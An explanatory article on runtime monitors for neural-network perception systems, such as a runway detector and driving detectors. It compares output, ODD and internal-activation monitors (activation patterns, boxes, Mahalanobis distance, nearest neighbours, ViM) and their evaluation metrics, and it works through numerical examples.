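# Runtime monitoring of a neural network's internal representations, compared with output monitors and operational-design-domain monitors

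## What does it mean for an input to be outside a model's competence?

A runtime monitor accepts or rejects a neural network's answers while the system that uses the network is operating. Engineers add monitors to perception systems in cars, aircraft and robots because a network returns an answer for every image it receives, and testing before deployment cannot cover everything a camera will record. When the monitor rejects an answer, the system can fall back on a safer action, such as braking the car or handing control to a pilot. Some monitors check the raw image or the conditions in which the camera took it, some check the network's final output, and others check its internal representation, the numbers the network computes in between. To compare monitors, researchers must first decide which inputs a monitor should reject, and they have defined these inputs in several different ways.

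### From an image to an accepted answer

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a system to find the runway in images from a camera on a landing aircraft. They used YOLOv5-n, a small object detector, and trained it on synthetic runway images from LARD, a public dataset.

The image enters the network as an array of pixel values, *x*. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. The numbers in the hidden layers are called features, or activations, *z*. The last layers turn features into logits, which are raw class scores, and another function converts these into probabilities or confidence scores between 0 and 1. The answer, *y*, is a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. The detector outputs only the boxes that pass a fixed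 confidence threshold.

A monitor runs alongside this chain. It is a function *m*(*x*) that equals 0 when it accepts the network's answer to *x* and 1 when it rejects it. Most monitors compute a score for how suspicious the case is and compare it with a threshold.

Whether a predicted box counts as correct depends on the chosen criterion. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Dario and colleagues required an IoU of at least 0.7, and they counted the whole image as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box where there was no runway. *LFA* (2026), which presents a monitor for object detectors in automated driving, uses a threshold of 0.5 and counts a frame as an error only when the detector misses an object. A box with an IoU of 0.6 would fail the first threshold but meet the second.

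### Three regions that do not coincide

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work. For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues specified a runway with distinctive markings, fully visible, in clear daylight without fog or rain, and an aircraft inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone is a set of numerical ranges, such as an along-track distance between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles and an angle within 4 degrees of the centreline. Engineers write these conditions down before any network exists, and an image belongs to the ODD if the camera took it while these conditions held.

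The training distribution is the statistical source of the training images. An input from that source is in-distribution, and any other input is out-of-distribution (OOD). The boundary between the two is not sharp. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) illustrated this with a classifier for small photographs of animals and vehicles. As they brightened the test images in three steps, its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Nothing in the data shows at which step the photographs stopped being in-distribution, and the researchers argue that only the training images themselves are unambiguously in-distribution.

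The third region is the model scope, the set of inputs on which a particular model is correct. If Ω(*x*) is the true answer for input *x* and *f*(*x*) is the model's answer, then the scope of *f* is

D_f = { *x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*) }.

Every input outside D_f is out-of-model-scope (OMS). A perfect monitor would accept exactly the inputs in D_f and reject the rest. The definition is precise once someone has decided what counts as correct, but classifying an input this way requires the true answer, which nobody has during a landing. Engineers can therefore locate the boundary only on labelled test images, and in flight a monitor can only estimate which side an input falls on. The scope is also specific to one model, so retraining the detector changes its scope but not the ODD.

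These invented cases show how the regions come apart for a runway detector whose training images include some from outside the approach cone.

| Image | In the ODD? | In the training distribution? | In the model scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, familiar kind of airport, but the box extends far beyond the runway | yes | yes | no |
| Clear day, runway in pale desert unlike any training image; the box fits | yes | no | yes |
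| The same desert, and the detector boxes a road | yes | no | no |
| Aircraft 4 nautical miles out, a distance common in the training set; the box fits | no | yes | yes |
| Dense fog, absent from the training set; the detector misses the runway | no | no | no |

The first row is an in-distribution error and the second is a case of generalisation. The experiments suggest that neither is rare.

The case in the fourth row does occur in real datasets. When Dario and colleagues compared the LARD training set with the approach cone, only 7,868 of its 12,212 images, about 64%, lay inside. They removed the others before training. Their diagram of the input space places both the training distribution and the model scope wholly inside the ODD. They present this as a choice, on the grounds that training data ought to represent the ODD and that images from outside it ought never to reach the model. That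 is a sensible aim for engineers, but it can be an inaccurate description of the datasets they actually have, as it was for LARD before the images were removed.

### Changed appearance and new content

Covariate shift is one of the two main ways inputs leave the training distribution. The content stays the same but its appearance changes. For example, fog, a defocused lens or sensor noise can change how a runway looks in an image, but it is still a runway and its corners are in the same place. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes this as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(*x*), while p(*y*|*x*), the relation between an input and its correct label, stays fixed.

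Semantic shift is a change in what the input shows or what it means. An image may contain a new kind of object that the training labels had no category for, such as a closed runway with large crosses painted on it. Hodge and colleagues call this label shift. They also include concept shift, in which the inputs look the same but the correct label changes. For example, an airport may turn a runway into a taxiway without repainting it. An input monitor that compares images with the training set cannot detect this change.

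The distinction between semantic novelty and covariate shift matters for monitoring because they affect correctness differently. As Guérin and colleagues point out, a classifier that must pick one of its known classes will always be wrong about an object from a new class. Under covariate shift, such as fog, the model may still be correct. A detector can be correct even on semantically novel images, because the right output for an image without a runway is an empty list, and a runway detector can return one for scenery it has never seen. The two shifts are also sometimes hard to separate. When fog is dense enough to hide the runway completely, it is unclear whether the image should keep its original label.

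### What the monitors are called

In most machine-learning papers, an "out-of-distribution (OOD) detector" is a monitor that reads features, logits or probabilities. The name comes from the test, in which researchers check whether the monitor can separate ordinary test images from images in another dataset. Guérin and colleagues objected that OOD and out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection are two ways of evaluating a monitor, and that the monitors themselves need not differ. Researchers can score the same monitor on whether it rejects images from another dataset or on whether it rejects the model's wrong answers.

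Dario and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same authors, later used the two terms to name kinds of monitor. They call a monitor an "OOD monitor" if it reads only the raw input, possibly with some metadata, and an "OMS monitor" if it reads the model's features or outputs. They draw this distinction to help with diagnosis. When an alarm comes from a hidden layer, an engineer cannot tell whether the image was unusual or the model misinterpreted an ordinary one, whereas an alarm from a monitor that doesn't use the model can only concern the image. This is a good argument, but the scheme groups internal and output monitors together, which is awkward for anyone who wants to compare the two.

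Two other usages conflict with this one. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, also work on runways and use the term "out-of-model-scope", but they mean that the internal representation lacks the task-relevant features on which the model's final layer relies. By that definition, an input could be out of scope even if the model's answer is correct. They use "OOD" for checks on the output side, such as disagreement among an ensemble of models. Hodge and colleagues, who write for safety engineers, use OOD detection to notice when a system has left its ODD, but they also apply the term to gaps in what the model has learned. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign with very few training images lies inside the ODD but outside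 what the model covers. A sign that the model failed to learn because of its training settings is a gap within the region the model otherwise covers. Hodge and colleagues call all three OOD, the first with respect to the ODD and the other two with respect to the model.

Naming a monitor by what it reads is simpler, and the survey *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) does this. From here on, an input monitor compares the raw input with the training data without using the model; an internal monitor reads hidden-layer activations; an output monitor reads only logits, probabilities or final predictions; and an ODD monitor checks, usually by rules on sensor data, whether the specified conditions hold. The terms "OOD" and "OMS" describe inputs. The OMS monitor that Dario and colleagues tested on the runway detector is an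 output monitor here because it reads the logits, although they count logits among the internal features.

### Counting accepted and rejected answers

Suppose the runway detector processes 1,000 images and gets 200 of them wrong, and a monitor sorts its answers as follows.

| | Answer wrong | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor rejects | 80 | 64 |
| Monitor accepts | 120 | 736 |

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) introduced three measures that describe this result, each as a share of all inputs. The safety gain is the share that the model got wrong and the monitor rejected, 80/1,000 = 0.08. The residual hazard is the share that the model got wrong and the monitor accepted, 0.12. The availability cost is the share that the model got right and the monitor rejected, 0.064. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to 0.20, the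 error rate without any monitor.

Other papers divide by different totals. Recall is the share of errors that the monitor catches, 80/200 = 0.40. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, 64/800 = 0.08, and precision is the share of rejected answers that were wrong, 80/144 or about 0.56. Recall equals the safety gain divided by the model's error rate. If a model erred on only 2% of images, a recall of 0.40 would give a safety gain of 0.008, so safety gains from different models are hard to compare without their error rates.

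These counts treat every error as equally dangerous and every image as a separate event. The original definitions instead add up the safety and mission progress that follow from an answer, and compare the totals with and without the monitor. Guerin and colleagues tried both approaches in 53 simulated runs in which a pedestrian steps out in front of a car. Counted frame by frame, their monitor looked good, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. When they counted collisions and driving time, about 15% of the runs ended in an accident without the monitor. The monitor prevented half of those accidents but cut availability by 80%, because each alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) accordingly treats system-level evaluation, which runs the same scenarios with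 and without the monitor, as a separate task, but most experiments on internal monitors evaluate only individual images.

Unlike these figures, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the alarm threshold. It is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen bad case a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5. With 200 errors and 800 correct answers, there are 160,000 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.90 means that the monitor ranks the equivalent of 144,000 of them correctly. The meaning of an AUROC also depends on which cases count as bad. Valentin and colleagues report 0.96 for their runway monitor, but their bad cases were image crops from which they had deliberately excluded all four runway corners. The figure therefore measures how well the monitor detects a missing runway,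 but does not show how well it would detect a badly placed keypoint on a clearly visible runway.

The "false positive rate at 95%" is the easiest metric to misread, because papers define it in opposite ways. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), the positive class is the normal input. The researcher sets the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of normal inputs, and the metric is the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses that convention. Papers on error detection treat errors as the positive class instead. In *DOCTOR* (2021), which scores an output monitor on misclassifications, the researcher sets the threshold so that the monitor rejects 95% of errors, and the metric is the share of correct answers that it also rejects.

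A value of 0.30 can therefore mean two things. In an OOD paper, it means that the monitor misses 30% of the unfamiliar inputs, which is a safety problem. In an error-detection paper, it means that the monitor on the runway detector would catch 190 of the 200 errors but also discard 240 of the 800 correct answers, which is an availability problem. Knowing the subfield is not enough to tell which meaning applies. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that some OOD papers count the unfamiliar inputs as positives and others count the normal ones, and that they cite one another without explaining the switch.

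## How does a monitor decide that an internal representation is unusual?

Engineers build most internal monitors in the same way, without changing the trained network. They choose a hidden layer, run the training images through the network and record the activations *z* at that layer. They then summarize these activations, such as by a set of patterns, a range for each neuron, or a mean and covariance for each class. In operation, the monitor scores how far the activations for a new image depart from this summary and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

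The summary describes only normal activations, so it can be built without examples of failure. But the monitor therefore measures how unfamiliar the activations are, not whether the answer is wrong.

The methods differ mainly in how they summarize the training activations, and an invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the monitored layer has only two neurons. For one class of training images, each neuron's activations have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and range from 0 to 4. The correlation between the neurons is 0.9, so the training points form a narrow diagonal band. Point A, at (3.5, 3.5), lies inside the band. Point B, at (3.5, 0.5), lies far from it, although each of B's two values is ordinary on its own.

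### Patterns of active neurons

Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. After a ReLU layer, each neuron is either off (zero) or on (positive), so a layer of *d* neurons produces a pattern of *d* bits. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, turned this into a monitor for image classifiers:

1. Run the training images through the network and keep those that it classifies correctly.
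2. Store the on/off pattern of each image in a set for its class.
3. Enlarge each set with every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ bits. The number of differing bits is called the Hamming distance.
4. In operation, raise an alarm if the new pattern is missing from the set for the class that the network has just predicted.

A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns, so an enlarged set can be too long to list. The researchers stored each set in a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that tests one bit at a time and merges branches that lead to the same result. Checking a pattern takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the set contains. The algorithm can also enlarge the set simply, by letting each bit of a stored pattern take either value in turn. The pattern 001 gives –01, 0–1 and 00–, where the dash marks the free bit. Together these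 cover 001 and the three patterns that differ from it by one bit.

In practice, a BDD can handle only about 200 neurons. For wider layers, Cheng and colleagues suggest monitoring only the neurons that most influence the predicted class, as measured by the gradient of the class's output with respect to each neuron. In the last hidden layer, this gradient is usually the weight connecting the neuron to the class.

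The tolerance γ has a large effect. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the network misclassified 1.19% of validation images. With γ = 0, the monitor raised an alarm on 7.66% of images, and 10.7% of those images were misclassified. With γ = 2, it raised an alarm on only 0.6% of images, and 31.7% of those were misclassified. The alarms were more often correct, but these figures imply that the share of all errors caught fell from about 69% to about 16%. In a traffic-sign classifier, a monitor for stop signs used a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer. With γ = 0, it flagged almost a third of the images, so the stored patterns were too specific. With γ = 3, it flagged 4.6%, and just over half of those were misclassified.

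In the two-neuron example, both neurons are on for A and for B, so the monitor accepts both points. Moving the cut from zero to each neuron's mean changes B's pattern to (1, 0), but the monitor still accepts B because about 7% of the training points, mostly near the centre of the band, have that pattern too.

A finer code does separate them. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) used two bits per neuron to distinguish four ranges of values. With cuts at 1, 2 and 3, B falls in the highest range for the first neuron and the lowest for the second, a combination that practically no training point would have. The disadvantage is that Hamming distance no longer reflects how far apart two ranges are. The codes 01 and 10 stand for adjacent ranges but differ in both bits, while 00 and 10, whose ranges are further apart, differ in only one.

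Other researchers have since removed the limit on the number of neurons. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a version that stores the patterns as a plain array on a graphics processor, compares a new pattern with all of them in parallel, and counts the differing bits. For convolutional layers, which produce a grid of values for each feature, it pools each grid into one number and sets the threshold between off and on at a chosen percentile.

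### Boxes around the training features

A box monitor uses the activation values themselves. In its simplest form, it stores the smallest and largest value each neuron takes on the training data and raises an alarm when any neuron leaves its range. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. In the example, the box is [0, 4] by [0, 4], and it contains both A and B because the ranges don't capture the correlation between the two neurons.

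In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) used several smaller boxes for each class. They divided the features of the correctly classified training images into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, and drew the tightest possible box around each cluster. They kept adding clusters until doing so improved the fit by less than a set proportion. In operation, the monitor accepts an answer if the features lie in any box for the predicted class.

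If k-means splits the example's diagonal band in half, one box runs from about 0 to 2.7 on both axes and the other from about 1.3 to 4. A lies in the upper box, but B lies in neither, so the monitor now rejects B.

This construction guarantees that the monitor accepts every image used to build it, so an alarm proves that the features lie outside everything recorded for that class. Cheng and colleagues claim the same certainty for their pattern sets and argue that it makes a monitor easier to certify than a statistical claim would. This certainty concerns only the stored set, not whether the network's answer is right. Another drawback is that a box must include even outlying training images. A single image with a value of 9 in one neuron would extend that neuron's range from [0, 4] to [0, 9], at least for its cluster.

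Boxes can also be too tight. If a class has *m* training images and a new image comes from the same source, the chance that a given neuron's value falls outside its recorded range is at most 2/(*m* + 1), or about 0.2% for 1,000 images. Over a layer of 84 neurons, these chances can add up to about 17%, or an alarm on one ordinary image in six. Clustering makes this worse because each box is then built from fewer images.

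Henzinger and colleagues had this problem with German traffic signs, for which they had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, so they used a coarser clustering and enlarged every box by 10%. On MNIST, with a network trained on five of the ten digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to remove all false alarms on the test images. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes another remedy, in which the monitor raises an alarm only when more than a set number of neurons fall outside their ranges.

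The researchers also tried other shapes. Balls were too coarse, since a ball has the same radius in every dimension while neurons vary over different ranges. Octagons add limits on each pair of neurons and would reject B even without clustering, but the time to check one grows with the square of the number of neurons. On MNIST, octagons on one layer took 121 seconds, whereas boxes on four layers took 2 seconds, detected more unfamiliar digits and raised fewer false alarms. Because the boxes used four layers and the octagons only one, the result favours boxes as a practical choice but doesn't show that the box is the better shape.

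### Tolerating small changes in the image

Enlarging every box by the same percentage is a crude way to avoid false alarms, because a tiny change in the image can change some neurons' values a lot and others hardly at all. Cheng instead calculated how much each neuron's value could change and built this into the monitor.

The calculation starts from a training image and allows every pixel to change by up to Δ. It then passes ranges of values, rather than single values, through the network. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(2*a* − *b*), where *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.3 and each may change by up to 0.1, then 2*a* is between 0.8 and 1.2 and *b* is between 0.2 and 0.4, so the neuron's value is between 0.4 and 1.0. Repeating this step layer by layer gives a lower bound *l* and an upper bound *u* for each monitored neuron. These bounds always contain the neuron's true values but are usually wider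 than necessary. The calculation can also start from a hidden layer, with Δ applied to the values there.

A box monitor then widens its ranges to include *l* and *u* for every training image. A pattern monitor stores 1 if *l* is above the cut, 0 if *u* is not above it, and "either" if the cut lies between them. A BDD can store "either" without taking extra space by leaving the bit out.

This guarantees that the monitor will not raise an alarm if every pixel of a new image is within Δ of the same pixel in some training image. The guarantee rules out false alarms on such images, but it does not ensure that the monitor catches any errors. If an attacker alters a training image by less than Δ per pixel and the network misclassifies the result, the monitor is certain to miss the error. The guarantee may not cover a second photograph of the same scene, because moving the camera slightly sideways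 can change the pixels along every edge by far more than a small Δ.

Cheng tested the method on a laboratory race track, with a network that turned camera images into waypoints for a vehicle. The standard monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of inputs and the robust one on 0.125%. At ten images a second, the standard monitor would raise a false alarm every 16 seconds and the robust one every 80 seconds. According to the paper, both monitors detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track at roughly the same rate, but it does not give the rates. Some other monitors in the study raised no false alarms but gave few warnings of any kind.

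### Distance from the centre of a class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarised each class by the mean of its features, μ_c. They also computed one covariance matrix, Σ, from the deviations of all training images from their own class means. The squared Mahalanobis distance of new features *z* from class *c* is

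d²(*z*, *c*) = (*z* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ_c).

The monitor calculates this for every class and uses the smallest value as its score. The inverse covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little.

In the example, A deviates from the mean by (1.5, 1.5) and B by (1.5, −1.5), so both have a squared Euclidean distance of 4.5. But the variance is 1.9 along the band and only 0.1 across it. A's squared Mahalanobis distance is therefore 4.5/1.9, or about 2.4, and B's is 4.5/0.1 = 45. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, 99% of the class has a squared Mahalanobis distance below 9.2, so B is clearly unusual.

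Lee and colleagues gave two reasons for using a Gaussian model. If each class has Gaussian features and all classes share one covariance matrix, the class probabilities have the same form as a softmax classifier's. They also found that assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the network's own output. These reasons give the model only limited support, because other distributions lead to the same softmax form, and good classification shows only that the class means are well separated. A monitor depends on the edges of each class, where a Gaussian model can be badly wrong even if the centres are right.

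In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found this kind of failure when they tested the monitor on two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They set the threshold so that the monitor accepted 95% of ordinary images, then tested it on images from NINCO, a separate dataset. The monitor wrongly accepted 31.3% of the NINCO images with one network, a vision transformer, and 58.2% with the other, SwinV2, although SwinV2 was the more accurate classifier.

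The researchers traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. In a Gaussian model with a thousand dimensions, all vectors in a class should have nearly the same length, but the lengths of SwinV2's vectors varied much more, both within and between classes. The Mahalanobis distance rose and fell with this length for familiar and unfamiliar images alike, so unfamiliar images with short feature vectors went undetected. This also explains why the method often fails on images that look easy to reject, such as a plain black square. Blank images tend to produce small activations. In the two-neuron example, an image that left both neurons at 0 would have a squared distance of only 4.2, and the monitor would accept it.

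Mahalanobis++, also called MDS++, addresses this by dividing each feature vector by its length, both before estimating the means and covariance and when scoring new inputs. The method therefore uses only the direction of the features. Across 44 ImageNet models, this normalisation consistently improved detection. It also made the features vary more similarly from class to class, as the shared covariance matrix requires. For SwinV2, the measured mismatch between classes fell from 0.26 to 0.12. For the vision transformer, it stayed at 0.05 because that network's features already fitted the shared-covariance model well.

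Another variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to the whole training set and subtracts the distance to that Gaussian from the class distance. It is meant to improve detection of unusual images that closely resemble the training data. Researchers comparing methods now use the normalised form of this variant as well as the original.

### Nearest neighbours and residuals

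*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) presents a method that makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It stores the normalised feature vectors of the training images. For a new image, it calculates the distance from the image's feature vector to every stored vector and uses the *k*-th smallest distance as the score. Using the tenth-nearest neighbour, for example, instead of the nearest prevents one stray training image from making an odd input look normal.

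In the two-neuron example, with 1,000 training points and no normalisation, A's tenth-nearest neighbour would be about 0.2 away and B's more than 1 away. The method would also work if the training points formed a curve or a ring, which a Gaussian or a few boxes would describe poorly.

However, the monitor must store the training features and search them for every image. *SENA* (2023), by Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, reduces the storage and searching by keeping only 10% of the training features. For each class, it estimates how densely the correctly classified images are packed around each feature vector and keeps the vectors in the densest areas. The score is the average distance from the new features to this sample. Monitors of this kind generally need no examples of failures, but SENA also uses misclassified training images to choose its threshold. Keeping only the densest areas removes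 outliers, as intended, but it also removes rare images that the network classifies correctly. If few of a runway detector's training images showed snow, a monitor built this way could reject snowy runways that the detector had learned to handle.

*ViM* (2022) starts from the observation that training features tend to vary mainly in a limited number of directions. The method finds these directions, which span the "principal subspace", and measures how much of a new feature vector lies outside them. That leftover part is the residual. It then converts the residual into an extra logit, as though "unfamiliar" were one more class, in three steps:

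1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the logits no longer need a constant term, find the principal subspace of the training features, and let *r* be the length of the new vector's residual.
2. Calculate the virtual logit ℓ₀ = α*r*, where α is the average largest logit in the training data divided by the average residual length. This puts ℓ₀ on the same scale as the ordinary logits.
3. Add ℓ₀ to the logits ℓ₁ to ℓ_C of the *C* classes and calculate its softmax probability,

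ViM = exp(ℓ₀) / (exp(ℓ₀) + exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ_C)).

The ViM score is large when the residual is large and the ordinary logits are small (*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, 2025). ViM is an internal monitor because it reads hidden-layer features, but it also uses the network's output.

If the origin in the two-neuron example stays at (0, 0), the principal direction is the diagonal. A's residual is 0 and B's is about 2.1. The average residual of the training points is about 0.25, so if the largest logit is typically 10, α is about 40. B's virtual logit is then about 84, far above any ordinary logit, so its ViM score is close to 1. A's virtual logit is 0 and its score is close to 0.

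The methods also differ on a third point, C, at (7, 7), which lies on the diagonal but far beyond all the training points.

| Monitor | A (3.5, 3.5) | B (3.5, 0.5) | C (7, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off pattern, cut at 0 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| One box | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Two boxes | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 2.4 | 45 | 26 |
| Distance to tenth neighbour, not normalised | about 0.2 | more than 1 | more than 4 |
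| Residual outside the principal direction | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |

C has no residual, so ViM would flag it only if its ordinary logits were unusually small. This is unlikely, because long feature vectors tend to produce large logits in a linear final layer. Any method that normalises the features would also accept C, because C points in the same direction as the class mean. Müller and Hein's results suggest that discarding length helps more than it harms on ImageNet models, but an engineer who expects failures with unusually strong activations has reason to check length separately.

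Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a score that measures how much a new image would increase the diversity of each class if it joined the training set. In their fast version, the monitor stores the leading direction of each class's normalised features and calculates the squared cosine between that direction and the new features. A smaller value means a more novel image. In the example, the value is 1 for A and 0.64 for B. The monitor then weights the results by the network's predicted class probabilities and, in some settings, subtracts a similar score for the whole dataset. Pasarkar and Dieng report that their method often matched or beat earlier ones, even when they built the monitor from only 1% of the training data.

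### Which layer to monitor, and what it costs

Most of these monitors read the last hidden layer or one close to it. Henzinger and colleagues state the underlying assumption that layers near the output produce similar values for inputs of the same class and different values for inputs of different classes. Earlier layers respond more to edges and textures, so their values can vary widely within a class.

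Lee and colleagues calculated the Mahalanobis score at different depths of a network trained on small photographs and found that, for several test datasets, earlier layers separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than the last layer did. When they combined all layers in a weighted sum, the share of unfamiliar house-number images that the monitor caught rose from 55% to 91%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images. They chose the weights by training a logistic regression, which needs examples of both normal and abnormal inputs. The combined monitor is therefore not strictly built from normal data alone, although the researchers report that they could tune it without any images from the unfamiliar datasets. According to Müller and Hein, researchers have since moved to using only the last hidden layer for Mahalanobis scores.

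Henzinger and colleagues combined layers more simply, accepting an answer only if the monitor on every layer accepted it. On MNIST, monitoring the last hidden layer was enough when the network had learned most of the digits. When it had learned only a few, a combination of layers caught more unfamiliar digits than any single layer. Under this rule, adding a layer can add alarms but not remove them. Most of the additional alarms in their test were correct, but that may not hold for other networks.

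The memory and computation a monitor needs depend mostly on the summary, since the network calculates the features anyway. The following estimates assume four bytes per number and a classifier with 1,000 classes, 2,048 features in the last hidden layer and a million training images, which is close to the size of ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Summary | Memory | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| One box per class | about 16 MB | 2,048 range checks, for the predicted class only |
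| Class means and shared covariance | about 25 MB | about 6 million multiplications |
| All training features, for nearest neighbours | about 8 GB | about 2 billion multiplications without a search index |
| One leading direction per class | about 8 MB | about 2 million multiplications |

The Mahalanobis estimate depends on the implementation. Pasarkar and Dieng give a number of multiplications proportional to *CD*², where *C* is the number of classes and *D* the number of features. Here that is about 4 billion. But because all classes share one covariance matrix, a program can transform the new features once and then compare them with 1,000 transformed class means, which takes roughly *D*² + *CD* multiplications. A nearest-neighbour search can also be faster with an index or a smaller sample, as in SENA.

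Measurements support the view that boxes take little computation. Henzinger and colleagues' monitor checked 10,000 MNIST images in about 2 seconds on a laptop while reading four layers. The on/off pattern monitor took 17 seconds to read one layer and ran out of memory when they tried to build it for a layer of 84 neurons. They report that building the boxes took 8 seconds, against 48 for the patterns, but the 8 seconds appear to exclude clustering, which took 159 seconds. Engineers build a monitor only once, so its running time usually matters more than its building time.

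### Object detectors

All of these methods assume that each image produces one feature vector and one predicted class. An object detector such as the runway detector can return several boxes or none, so an engineer must first decide which features the monitor should check.

One solution is to treat each predicted bounding box as a small classification problem. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, proposes regions that may contain an object. It then extracts a feature vector for each region and passes it through fully connected layers, which assign a class and adjust the bounding box. In their survey, Schotschneider and colleagues describe a monitor by Wu and colleagues that applies the box method to features from these layers. The monitor checks each detected object's features against the boxes for its predicted class. According to the survey, it performed well on two driving datasets and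 added little computation.

Such a monitor can check an object that the detector reported, but it may have nothing to check when the detector misses one. If the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no predicted box and no feature vector for that pedestrian. This is a serious gap in a driving system, where a missed pedestrian is usually more dangerous than a false one. The runway detector partly avoids the problem because its operational design domain specifies exactly one runway in view, so an empty list of detections is suspicious. Most detectors can't rely on this check because the number of objects in view isn't fixed. A road, for example, may have any number of pedestrians, including none.

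A monitor can avoid depending on the predicted boxes by reading features across the whole image. Cheng and colleagues suggested in 2018 that their patterns should work directly on YOLO, the detector family that includes the runway detector, because YOLO divides the image into a grid and makes proposals in every cell. They did not test this. Most cells contain only background, so the stored patterns would have to cover every ordinary kind of sky, road and building as well as the objects.

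*Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) describes a method of this kind for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. The monitor takes the feature vector at each location in the image and averages its distances to the *k* nearest vectors in a library of training features. These averages form a map of how unfamiliar each part of the image is. An unknown obstacle on the road can have a high value on this map even if the network labels it as road. This method takes much more computation than using a single vector per image, since a feature map with 5,000 locations and a library of 10,000 vectors requires 50 million distance calculations for each image.

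A map of unfamiliarity cannot reveal every missed object, because detectors also miss familiar things, such as a distant pedestrian who covers only a few pixels and whose features may look like ordinary background. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues that is designed to detect missed objects directly. It uses activations from several depths of the main network in a 3D detector that works on laser-scanner data rather than camera images. The monitor detected these errors better when it included earlier layers than when it used the final layer alone, perhaps because earlier layers retain traces of small objects that later layers discard.

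## Can a monitor learn to predict errors from internal activations?

Boxes, distances and stored patterns measure how unusual the activations are. An engineer who has a record of the network's mistakes can instead train a second model to recognise the activations that tend to accompany a wrong answer. Researchers call this supervised failure prediction, or introspection, and it takes four steps:

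1. Run the trained network, without changing it, on inputs whose true answers are known.
2. Record the activations for each input and mark whether the network's answer was right or wrong.
3. Train a small model, the error predictor, to estimate the probability of a wrong answer from the activations.
4. In operation, raise an alarm when this probability passes a threshold.

An error predictor directly estimates how likely the network is to be wrong. A distance monitor gives a familiar kind of image a low score even if the network regularly gets such images wrong, whereas an error predictor can learn that pattern. But it needs examples of errors, and a good network makes few. If a network errs on 2% of images, an engineer must label about 50,000 images to collect 1,000 errors. The network's own training images are a poor source of errors because it has already learned to get most of them right.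 Retraining the network also changes the activations each image produces, so the engineer has to record them and train the predictor again.

Some early work on object detectors predicted a performance figure, usually mean average precision (mAP), instead of a yes-or-no error. mAP combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are wrong. Rahman and colleagues showed in 2021 that pooled activation statistics were a useful proxy for a frame's mAP, then trained a network to estimate mAP over a sliding window of frames, as reported in *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026). But a high mAP can hide a dangerous error. A detector that finds 19 of 20 pedestrians does well on this measure even if the one it misses is directly in front of the car. Yatbaz and colleagues add that a monitor has to decide whether to raise an alarm, and predicting an average does not directly answer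 that.

### Missed objects in laser scans

Yatbaz and colleagues built TRIM, a monitor that predicts whether the detector CenterPoint has missed something. CenterPoint finds vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in the point clouds from a car's laser scanner (LiDAR), and the researchers left it unchanged. They considered a corridor ahead of the car, 50 metres long and 11 metres wide, and labelled a frame as an error if any road user there had no predicted box of the right class within 3 metres of its centre. A frame therefore gets the same label whether the detector missed a pedestrian completely or placed them 4 metres from their true position.

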